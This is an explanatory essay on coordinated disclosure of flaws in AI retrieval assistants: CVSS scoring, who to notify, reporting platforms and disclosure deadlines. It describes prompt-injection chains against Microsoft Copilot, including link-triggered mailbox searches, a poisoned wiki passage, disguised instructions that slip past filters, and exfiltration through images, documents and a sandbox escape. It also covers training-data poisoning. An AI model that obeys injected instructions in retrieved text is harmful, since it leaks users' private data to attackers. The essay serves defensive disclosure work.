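Vendors and finders can agree that a weakness is a vulnerability and still disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published details of SearchLeak, a flaw in the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that a victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and files, and the attacker received the results, which could include login codes, meeting notes and salary information.

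The attacker put the hostile instruction in a link rather than in the knowledge base, but the assistant's retrieval still gave the attacker access to the data. The attack also needed two familiar kinds of web flaw, so Microsoft could block it without solving prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability before Varonis published.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which is high, and Varonis called it critical.

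Both numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns answers to fixed questions into a score. For a flaw like this, the score is the sum of a part for impact and a part for ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place. The two organisations agreed on the impact, a serious loss of confidentiality, which contributes about 3.60. They disagreed about whether the victim has to do anything:

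Microsoft, user must act: 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, rounded up to 6.5

US database, no action needed: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

By Varonis's own account, the victim has to click a link, so Microsoft's answer looks correct. The choice raised the flaw's severity rating from medium to high even though the same data were at risk.

Microsoft, like the finders, called the flaw "Critical". Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives that rating on the company's own severity scale, alongside the CVSS score of 6.5. A critical CVSS score starts at 9.0, so a reader who sees only one of Microsoft's two ratings could get the wrong impression of the other.

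Flaws with similar descriptions can receive very different scores. In March 2026, Microsoft published a Copilot flaw with the same title and one-sentence description as SearchLeak, but scored it 5.3 because the attack was harder to carry out. In May, Microsoft published another flaw with that title, which received a 7.5 because the victim didn't have to do anything.

The formula works less well for the false wiki page, because someone must first decide whether a wrong answer is a loss of integrity. Suppose the attacker needs an ordinary staff account and the victim must ask a question. The score is then 0 if the scorer counts no loss of integrity, 3.5 for a low loss and 5.7 for a high loss. The score therefore depends on how the scorer settles the dispute over definitions, and a researcher who includes one should explain how she chose the integrity value.

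### A CVE identifier for a service customers can't patch

When software runs on customers' own machines, a CVE identifier helps administrators find out which versions are affected and whether they have installed the fix. Copilot's customers have no installed version to update. For SearchLeak, Microsoft told readers that they did not need to do anything and that it had issued the identifier for transparency. It tagged the record of another Copilot flaw "exclusively-hosted-service", which means that customers have no patch to install.

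The CVE number is still useful for identifying a flaw. At least four Copilot flaws published between March and June 2026 share the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and only their CVE numbers reliably distinguish them. A customer can use CVE-2026-42824 to match Microsoft's short notice with Varonis's detailed account and the score in the US database.

Customers can also learn from a public record that their data may have been exposed before the repair. A company could then search its logs for the kind of suspicious Copilot link that Taler describes, and consider whether it has to inform anyone. SearchLeak's record doesn't include the dates when the weakness first appeared and when Microsoft removed it, so a security team can't tell from it which months of logs to search. Microsoft reported that it knew of no exploitation, but customers have no independent way to check.

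OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for faults on its own servers. It assigns them to serious, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, and excludes misconfigurations. If a researcher found a leak like SearchLeak in ChatGPT's servers, OpenAI might accept the report, pay her and fix the fault without creating a CVE record. The lack of a record wouldn't mean that OpenAI had rejected her report. A buyer who compared the two companies by counting CVE records could also wrongly conclude that the one with fewer had the safer assistant.

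## Who should be told when no single vendor owns the problem?

When several organisations control parts of a weakness, a researcher should send full details to those that can fix it, and tell the others later and in less detail. If more than two or three vendors are involved, she will probably need a coordinator. Coordinators have decades of practice with ordinary software, but their arrangements for AI are new. A form launched in July 2026 is meant to send one report to everyone affected, but at launch it could reach only a few organisations.

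### One attack and four kinds of recipient

Suppose a company builds its handbook assistant with Ferry, a fictional open-source retrieval framework that a few volunteers maintain. For questions on employment law, the assistant also reads a public wiki that anyone can edit. A researcher installs Ferry and a copy of the wiki on her own machine, then adds a false passage to the copy. It gives the legal notice period as one week instead of four and includes an instruction to disregard other sources. She asks each of three companies' models 100 questions through Ferry, and they give the wrong answer 80, 65 and 30 times.

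Ferry pastes handbook pages and wiki pages into the prompt without marking which is which. When the researcher changes the code to label wiki text as coming from outside, the wrong answers fall to 25, 20 and 5. The maintainers can therefore reduce the problem most with a single change, but some of the weakness remains in the models.

| Party | What it could change | What it needs to know | What early notice risks |
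|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry's maintainers | Label outside text by default, and let deployers rank the handbook above the wiki | The settings, passages, test script and results with and without the label | A fix in a public code repository may reveal the weakness before deployers have updated |
| The three model companies | Train their models to resist instructions in retrieved text | The prompts their own model received and how often the attack worked | More people hold the details, with little prospect of a quick repair |
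| The wiki's host | Hold edits from new accounts for review, or offer a feed of reviewed pages | That assistants read the wiki, and what a hostile edit looks like | Volunteer editors may discuss the report on public pages |
| Deployers | Disconnect the wiki or use only reviewed pages | Which versions and settings are exposed, and what to switch off | Nobody has a full list of them, so telling them all is close to publishing |

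The researcher should start with the maintainers. She can write to the model companies at the same time, but each company needs only the results for its own model. The wiki's host can wait, because she planted nothing on the live site, so there is nothing to remove. If she finds that somebody has already made a similar edit there, telling the host becomes most urgent.

### How the FIRST guidelines handle several vendors

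The ISO standards on disclosure deal mainly with cases involving one finder and one vendor. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, covers more complicated cases in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), which divides vendors by their place in the supply chain. Ferry is upstream of the company's assistant because the assistant is built from it. The three model companies are peers, and peers may share a weakness without sharing code.

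A researcher who attacked only her own installation may still need to tell someone. FIRST says that a flaw in an experimental product with no users generally needs no coordination, unless similar products may have the same flaw or the flaw belongs to a new class. Many isolated RAG tests fall under at least the first exception.

The guidelines also cover the case where a finder reports to only one of several vendors that use the same component. That vendor can pass the report to whoever publishes the component, or to a coordinator. When nobody does this, a weakness can last for years. "Httpoxy", a flaw in how web servers pass information to programs, was found in 2001 and rediscovered many times. Nobody investigated its effect on other vendors' versions until 2016, when an exploit turned up in real use. The investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers.

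All the parties should agree on a publication date, because one vendor's fix can show attackers where to look in another's product. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendors and the reporter to publish at the same time. That is hard for Ferry, whose maintainers might add the label in a week while the model companies need months to train better models. It would make more sense to tie the date to the release of Ferry's fix, which removes most of the danger, and treat better models as a separate improvement.

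FIRST also describes a limited public notice before the fix. The notice can name the product, the worst likely effect and where an advisory will appear, but must not hint at how the attack works. In April 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that fixes for serious flaws would arrive five days later. Ferry's maintainers could likewise tell deployers to expect an important release on Tuesday, without mentioning wikis or labels.

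### What CERT/CC can do for the researcher

A coordinator can find the right contacts, pass information between vendors and give a technical opinion when they disagree, but it can't order anyone to fix anything. If one model company sends the researcher to a feedback form, as OpenAI did with the CtrlRAG team, the coordinator can still work with the others.

CERT/CC has used a web platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) since 2020. A researcher reporting a weakness describes it, the conditions an attacker needs and the affected version. She can use a pseudonym on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, but CERT/CC passes her contact details to vendors unless she objects. Vendors and reporters need accounts to take part in a case, and CERT/CC promises to respond to both within three days.

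If several coordinators are involved, FIRST recommends choosing one to lead. Otherwise two of them may give the model companies different publication dates, and one may publish while the other is still waiting for Ferry's fix.

Even an agency that coordinates vulnerability reports can be hard to reach about its own security problems. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's internal access keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He also tried a CISA platform meant for flaws in other organisations' products, but the agency learned of the problem from a journalist. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined.

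Six days after publishing that account, CISA and four allied agencies advised vendors to keep vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support and to acknowledge them within two or three business days. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) adds that the advice covers online services as well as software makers, and that a vendor can use an outside coordinator instead of, or alongside, its own programme.

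### A precedent from training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues also had a scattered set of parties to notify when they studied attacks on training data, which did not involve retrieval. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines image collections that their maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and replace the pictures. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two large collections.

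The second attack targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use for training. An attacker who can predict when a snapshot will reach an article can make a false edit just beforehand, leaving volunteers too little time to reverse it.

The team notified the maintainers of ten affected datasets and suggested low-overhead defences. Six of the datasets then added cryptographic hashes, which let anyone downloading a file check whether it has changed. The team also wrote a patch to let a popular download tool make this check. It told Wikipedia about the snapshot attack and possible defences, but the paper reports no change there.

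The maintainers could act because the researchers brought them a specific fix within their control. The same fix wouldn't help Ferry, because a wiki page on employment law has to change when the law does, whereas a training image should stay the same once it's catalogued.

### A panel for disputes and a centre for routing

A coordinator can give an opinion in a dispute, but a vendor may still insist that its model behaved as intended. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel to settle such disagreements. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor sets these out in a public model card, which describes what the model is for and which faults the vendor doesn't plan to fix.

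The researcher sends sample inputs with the outputs the model shouldn't have produced. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether they violate the card. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the researcher chose only the questions that worked. If she appeals, the panel can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show her. If the panel sides with her, it officially recognises the flaw, which is supposed to start the vendor's repair process.

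The arrangement was tried at DEF CON 32, a 2024 security conference, where a panel mediated disputes over reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as proof that structured outside testing can work at scale. However, the participants had been given a model card with a defined scope, and a panel has much less to judge by when the vendor hasn't written one.

In the Ferry case, the panel would solve only part of the problem. It could decide whether one company's model violated its own card, but all three companies might have excluded instructions in retrieved text from the scope of their cards. Cattell and colleagues want cards to describe whole systems, including the parts that protect the model. Even then, a panel could find Ferry's maintainers in violation only if they had promised some separation between the handbook and the wiki.

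In March 2025, a paper by 34 authors proposed an organisation to route flaw reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, calls it a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive standard reports, send them to developers, model hosts, application makers and government agencies, and decide how long to wait before making sensitive flaws public. Each report about a model's output would include figures on how often the fault appears, like the researcher's 80, 65 and 30.

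Longpre and Appel base their argument on what they call transferable flaws, which appear in one system and are often present in similar ones. A centre that received three reports of the same weakness would see that they matched, while three companies that each received one report might not. But Longpre and Appel concede that companies build models into products without the public knowing, so even a centre would find it hard to list every provider that needs a report.

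### How a FLARE-AI report reaches CERT/CC

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build some of this routing. Its designers surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to tell a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

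Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Sending such material as evidence may be illegal, so the system directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities. For the Ferry attack, only the second answer is yes, so the form treats the case as a vulnerability. The form requires six fields and offers up to 30.

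The system then produces a machine-readable report. By default, the system keeps no copy, and the researcher can download the report and distribute it herself. If she wants the system to send it, she chooses from a list of recipients that the system has preselected based on her answers.

One of these routes leads to VINCE. FLARE-AI can convert the report to CERT/CC's format. Specialists at CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI security team then review it and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also issue CVE identifiers and public vulnerability notes.

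The paper describes automatic delivery to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. In the launch announcement of 1 July 2026, however, Zhu and colleagues called the system a demonstration that could produce the report and the list of recipients, but could deliver only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive reports. A researcher using it then would have had to send some copies herself.

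The list may also be incomplete for a case like Ferry. When a report names a model, the system adds that model's developer, along with suitable coordinators and databases. Ferry's maintainers and the wiki's host don't develop a model, so the system may leave them out. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, so the researcher should check that the list includes the people best able to fix the problem.

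Since the launch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced the vulnerability reporting platform it sponsored at Carnegie Mellon with VINCE-NT, which it runs itself and opened on 17 September 2026. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reported that active cases would move to the new platform within weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) lists stronger support for cases with several parties among the improvements.

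CERT/CC still accepts reports through the older VINCE, but it says that reports meant for CISA have had to go through VINCE-NT since 17 November. A researcher whose FLARE-AI report goes to the older platform shouldn't assume that CISA will act on it. If she wants the agency's help, she should also file with VINCE-NT.

### Leaks, silence and too many deployers

The most serious objection to wide notice is that somebody will leak the report. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. With 50, it is about 64%. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of recipients for any plausible figure. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI stores nothing, which removes that target, but copies remain in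 the recipients' inboxes.

The researcher can reduce the damage from a leak by giving most recipients less detail. A model company doesn't need the script that attacks its competitors, and the wiki's host doesn't need the passage that worked best. FIRST suggests that groups sharing confidential reports could expel members who leak them, which may deter a company that depends on the group's warnings. But if the researcher tells only a few parties and an attacker finds the weakness independently, the others will have had no time to prepare.

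Another objection is that recipients ignore reports they can't act on. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already receive more reports than they can handle. In July, disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), reported that an Anthropic programme had found 6,202 severe flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which handles software flaws that AI discovers, also discloses through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CERT/CC may therefore also have less attention to give Ferry's report.

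A form that preselects recipients could worsen this by making it easy to write to people who have no part in the repair. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports specialists' concerns that FLARE-AI will have to filter out irrelevant reports and will need backing from bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. A bill in the US Congress might supply some of that authority by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set reporting standards and keep a central database.

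More detailed reports would also help. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model's version and whether the tester reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. The researcher can also open each message with the change she wants that recipient to make. If she can't think of one, she probably shouldn't send the message before publication. If a party that controls a repair hasn't replied by a stated deadline, she can escalate to a coordinator.

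The third objection, that deployers are too numerous to contact, is correct, but the researcher doesn't have to contact them one by one. Ferry's maintainers can publish a new version and an advisory, and warn any large users they know of. A deployer who installs updates promptly may be protected without reading the advisory. FIRST gives the example of an OpenSSL flaw that the maintainers fixed in June 2015 but didn't recognise as a vulnerability until May 2016. Vendors who had taken the whole 2015 release were safe eleven months before those who took only the fixes with CVE identifiers.

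Some companies will have rewritten the part of Ferry that assembles the prompt, so the update's new default won't affect them. The advisory therefore needs to include a plain instruction that works without the update, such as to disconnect any source that strangers can edit.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026

Most of these practices are voluntary, but manufacturers that sell in the European Union now have some legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most commercial hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within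 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the manufacturer has a month for the final report.

The researcher's experiment wouldn't trigger the reporting deadline, because nobody has maliciously used the weakness against a real system. A hostile edit to the live wiki might trigger it, if the edit misled users of a commercial assistant and the manufacturer accepted that this was a vulnerability. The Act also lets the researcher report the weakness voluntarily to a national response team, which could serve as another coordinator.

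A hosted RAG service that customers reach only through a browser generally falls outside the Act. It may instead come under NIS 2, a separate EU law on the security of important services. But if a desktop assistant can't answer questions without its manufacturer's own retrieval server, the server counts as part of the product. The providers of two RAG services that work the same way can therefore have different duties because only one service comes with an installed program.

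The Act doesn't cover Ferry's volunteers as long as they don't supply the framework commercially, but it treats a company that sells software containing Ferry as a manufacturer. From December 2027, when most of the Act's other duties begin, that company will have to report any vulnerability it finds in Ferry to the maintainers. The company can't use FLARE-AI to meet its duties to the authorities, because FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators.

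## How long should researchers wait before publishing?

Researchers should set a publication date when they first report a leak, based on how long the vendor needs to fix it. If they wait until the underlying weakness is fixed, they may never publish. In November 2026, two prominent security teams announced that they would shorten their usual 90-day wait, eventually to 30 days for serious flaws. Microsoft has often taken longer than 30 days to fix leaks in Copilot, so a strict 30-day rule could give attackers the details before the leak is fixed.

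### What a disclosure window trades off

A longer disclosure window gives the vendor more time to fix a weakness, but it leaves customers unwarned for longer if someone else finds the weakness.

A simple model of how that risk grows assumes that other people find the flaw at a constant rate r per day. The chance that at least one of them has found it by day t is then 1 − exp(−rt). The table uses two invented rates, one that gives a 5% chance of rediscovery in 90 days (r ≈ 0.00057) and one that gives 50% (r ≈ 0.0077).

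| Days after the report | Chance at 5% per 90 days | Chance at 50% per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| 60 | 3.4% | 37.0% |
| 90 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 240 | 12.8% | 84.3% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about three percentage points at the low rate and 29 at the high one. But publishing sooner reduces users' exposure only if it makes the vendor work faster. If a vendor would need 90 days under the longer window and the researcher keeps quiet until the repair, the expected number of days on which an outsider knows of the flaw is 90 − (1 − exp(−90r))/r, or about two days at the low rate and 25 at the high one. If she publishes on day 30, attackers know of the flaw every day from then until the repair. The shorter window therefore reduces exposure only if the vendor finishes by about day 32 at the low rate, or day 52 at the high one.

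The model doesn't account for the possibility that the next finder is another honest researcher, or that an attacker knew about the flaw before the first report. It also leaves out jumps in the rate, which may happen when somebody publishes a similar flaw or releases a better AI model. The comparison of exposed days counts a day when one outsider knows about the flaw the same as a day when everyone does, which makes early publication look better than it is. But it also leaves out customers who read the warning and protect themselves, which has the opposite effect.

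### The deadlines announced in November 2026

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious software flaws, was dropping its "90 + 30" rule. Since 2021, the team had given vendors up to 90 days to repair a flaw, then waited another 30 days for users to install the patch. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has repaired it. The wait will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

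Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people find the same one. Attackers can also use a model to work out a flaw from its patch, and she thinks vendors should assume this takes almost no time. If so, the additional 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. She adds that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate with the vendor over each one.

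Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports Anthropic makes from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

Anthropic gives similar reasons, arguing that the older norms assumed that repairs happened at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw. It has seen more rediscovery as models have improved, but neither company published a rediscovery rate, so a researcher can't tell which column of the table is more accurate.

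Both teams make exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero handles such flaws under a separate Google policy. Project Zero may publish early if others have revealed the details, and will do so if the vendor asks. It has occasionally allowed more time for hardware flaws, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

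These rules apply to what the two teams report to others. University researchers don't have to follow them, and the rules don't guarantee that a flaw someone reports in Gemini or Claude will be fixed within 30 days.

The argument about patches also applies to some RAG products more than others. A fix in the public code of Ferry, the fictional retrieval framework, would show attackers the weakness, so the maintainers should publish their advisory the same day. Attackers can't read Microsoft's repairs to Copilot, because the company makes them on its own servers. Anthropic still sees some value in a delay, and will wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it shares full technical details.

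### Should a minor flaw get more time?

Anthropic gives vendors 15 more days for less serious flaws, while Project Zero gives them the same time for all flaws. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with it, but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Her team also reports only serious flaws, so it seldom has to set a deadline for minor ones.

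She is right about the likelihood of rediscovery. At the higher rate in the model, waiting 45 days instead of 30 raises it from 20.6% to 29.3%, whatever the flaw does. But the expected harm also depends on how much damage the flaw can do. If a vendor's engineers can repair only one of two flaws this month, starting with the worse one is better for users, and Anthropic's rule makes that easier.

The rule's drawback is that people disagree about severity. Microsoft gave SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that Varonis found, a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. If the rule had used these scores, the first would have allowed 45 days and the second only 30. A researcher who wants to adjust her window for severity should therefore propose a date in her first message and use the data at risk to explain it.

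### Can vendors and maintainers work that fast?

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. The vendors worried most that attackers would learn about unrepaired flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers might repair the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

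Others doubt that the people fixing vulnerabilities can keep up at all. ITPro reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out and give up. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, its director of coordinated disclosure, thinks teams can no longer solve the problem by patching faster.

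Large vendors are also struggling to keep up with newly found flaws. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a Microsoft meeting in May 2026 about flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In April, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, one of the services Copilot searches for documents. It was finding flaws faster than Microsoft could patch them, so the company concentrated on the most dangerous. A manager told staff to expect the rest of the world to catch up by 31 May.

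Both sides can use that meeting as evidence. Microsoft had too many serious flaws to repair quickly, which supports the vendors' request for time. But its own staff expected attackers to find the same flaws within weeks, and a longer wait before publication wouldn't have prevented attackers from finding them.

Silvanovich answered the concern about volunteers with Project Zero's own record. According to ITPro, she wrote that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one, which took 31. This is encouraging, but Project Zero holds its reports to a high standard, and the figure doesn't show how long the projects took to fix flaws reported by others. The projects also made these fixes under the old rule, so they apparently didn't need a shorter deadline.

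The record also does not show how quickly a vendor can repair a RAG product. Adding a missing permission check may take an afternoon, but making a model less likely to follow instructions in a retrieved email could require new training and weeks of tests to confirm that it still answers ordinary questions. Anthropic promises to include a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible, and a RAG researcher can do the same by suggesting a change to the software around the model, such as blocking images from outside the company.

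### Three sets of Copilot leaks

Three public cases show how long such repairs have taken at Microsoft. EchoLeak let a stranger steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click anything, so the researchers who found it called it a "zero-click" attack. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal and needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. ReLeak was a group of three zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

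| Case | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | First attempt in April, complete by 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

The EchoLeak dates come mainly from Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, which found the flaw. He spoke to Goldman (2025) for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The CoSnitch dates come from *CoSnitch* (2026), an account by Varonis, which found that flaw.

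Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, found ReLeak. Simonovich published the team's findings in *ReLeak* (2026). Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives the range of report dates, and Infosecurity Magazine took the repair dates from Cato's timeline.

EchoLeak took more than four months to repair, and CoSnitch took about eight. The repair times for the three ReLeak flaws are uncertain because the available dates don't show exactly when Cato reported each one. Microsoft repaired one in 28 to 50 days and the other two in 83 to 109. Under a strict 30-day rule, attackers would have had the details of EchoLeak, CoSnitch and at least two of the ReLeak flaws before the repairs. Under a 90-day rule, the two slower ReLeak repairs might have come before publication.

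These dates don't show how fast Microsoft could have worked under a firm deadline. They also come from a single vendor, and researchers may be more likely to publicise leaks that are hard to fix than ones a vendor fixes in a week.

Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a flaw of this kind. The attack was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft then found more problems in May, after its first attempt at a fix. Aim waited until the fix was complete before publishing. It hoped publication would alert other vendors whose products might have similar flaws, but until then those vendors and their customers had no warning from Aim.

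The wait was still reasonable for Copilot's own customers. Ravia (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. A company that learned of it in February could therefore have protected itself only by giving up Copilot.

CoSnitch shows why the rediscovery rate may not stay constant. At 240 days, roughly the time Microsoft took, the model gives a 12.8% or 84.3% chance that someone else has found the flaw, depending on the rate used. During that time, Varonis published SearchLeak, which also began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Next Web noted that Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, had used the same one-click technique. A reader of either account might have looked for other dangerous links and found CoSnitch. Varonis saw no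 evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, but researchers with several related reports open should try to agree on one publication date for all of them.

Once Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch, Varonis had little reason to wait. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* told customers they didn't need to do anything.

### When no complete repair exists

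Each of these repairs closed a way for an attacker to reach Copilot or get data out of it, but Copilot still couldn't reliably separate retrieved text from its user's instructions. Willison (2025) argues that the same danger arises whenever a system can read private data, receives text from an attacker and can send data out. EchoLeak was an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. Gruss believes a lasting repair requires redesigning the models or the applications around them, which nobody can expect within 90 days.

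Suppose a researcher finds that the handbook company's assistant, which also reads employees' mail, can be made to send private messages to a stranger. She could publish everything immediately, which is easiest to defend if attackers are already using the leak or if customers can stop it themselves by disconnecting the mailbox. This would have been a poor choice for EchoLeak, because customers had no setting to stop the leak themselves and Microsoft's fix was months away.

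She could instead wait until the vendor closes the route the messages leave by. This protects the product's customers and sets an end to the wait, provided that she and the vendor agree on what counts as closing the route. They might agree that she can publish once the assistant stops loading images from outside addresses, even though the model would still obey hidden instructions. If the vendor keeps finding new problems, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, she needs a final date that doesn't depend on the repair. Otherwise, users of other assistants with the same weakness could go unwarned indefinitely.

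The researcher could also publish the class of weakness now and hold back the exact sequence of steps that works on this product. She could warn that an assistant which reads outside email may leak private files, and advise companies not to give an assistant access to both until their vendor has tested for this weakness. She would leave out the product's name, the wording that got past its filter and the service that carried the data out. Companies that deploy other products could then act on the warning, and the affected vendor would still have time to fix its product.

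The warning could tell attackers where to look. If it raised the rediscovery rate from the model's low value to its high one, the chance that someone else would find the chain in the next 60 days would rise from 3.4% to 37.0%. A warning about a new kind of attack could have an effect that large. Indirect prompt injection was already well known when Aim reported EchoLeak, so a general reminder about it would probably have raised the rate much less. But Aim considered its technique new, and describing it in detail might have helped an attacker build the rest of the chain.

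For most leaks of this kind, the best plan is therefore to publish the general warning early, if it gives deployers something useful to do, and release the chain when the vendor closes the route or the deadline passes. Project Zero's new policy suits such cases because the team no longer has to decide whether a flaw counts as fixed before publishing. It can instead describe how far users are protected, since for many RAG weaknesses they are only partly protected.

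The plan needs changing for the false wiki page about parental leave, because no data leaves the company and the vendor therefore has no data route to close. If the vendor agrees to rank approved pages above pages that anyone can edit, the researcher can wait for that release. If the vendor replies that the assistant is working as designed, waiting longer won't produce a fix, so she can publish after giving the vendor a little time to prepare its customers.

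### Did repairing EchoLeak make ReLeak harder?

ReLeak is a rough test of closing one route at a time, since the same team attacked the same product more than a year later. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that failed in the original attack. Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions missed the attacker's email, and Copilot's link removal missed an alternative way of writing a link. An image then loaded automatically through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser's security policy allowed, and loading it sent the data to the attacker.

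The filter failed again in 2026. EchoLeak and ReLeak both succeeded with ordinary-sounding requests. The EchoLeak email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. In ReLeak, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

One of the new routes also resembled the old one. Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server, much as Teams had done. In 2025, Ravia had published the list of addresses from which Copilot's web page could load images, and Bing was on it. After closing the Teams route, Microsoft could have checked whether other services on the list would forward data the same way. But Bing may have changed since then, so the leak may not have existed in 2025.

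The other two routes used Copilot's ability to create documents and run code. In one, Copilot created a document containing a link, which one of Microsoft's background services then opened. In the other, it ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to outside networks, but the researchers found a way around the restriction. A vendor that adds such features can create new ways for data to leak faster than it closes the old ones.

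The repairs stopped the original EchoLeak chain, so attackers had to find another, and neither Microsoft nor the finders knew of any customer who had lost data in either case. But each ReLeak route worked independently, so after Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, an attacker could still have stolen the same messages through images or documents for nearly two months.

This also justified a single publication date for all three. Publishing the sandbox flaw in September would probably have shown attackers how to disguise instructions for the two routes that were still open. Cato waited until 18 days after the last repair. Even then, Infosecurity Magazine found a public CVE record only for the sandbox flaw, so customers had to rely on Cato's account of the other two. According to Sophos, Microsoft's advisory for EchoLeak appeared the day after its monthly security release, the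 same day Aim published.

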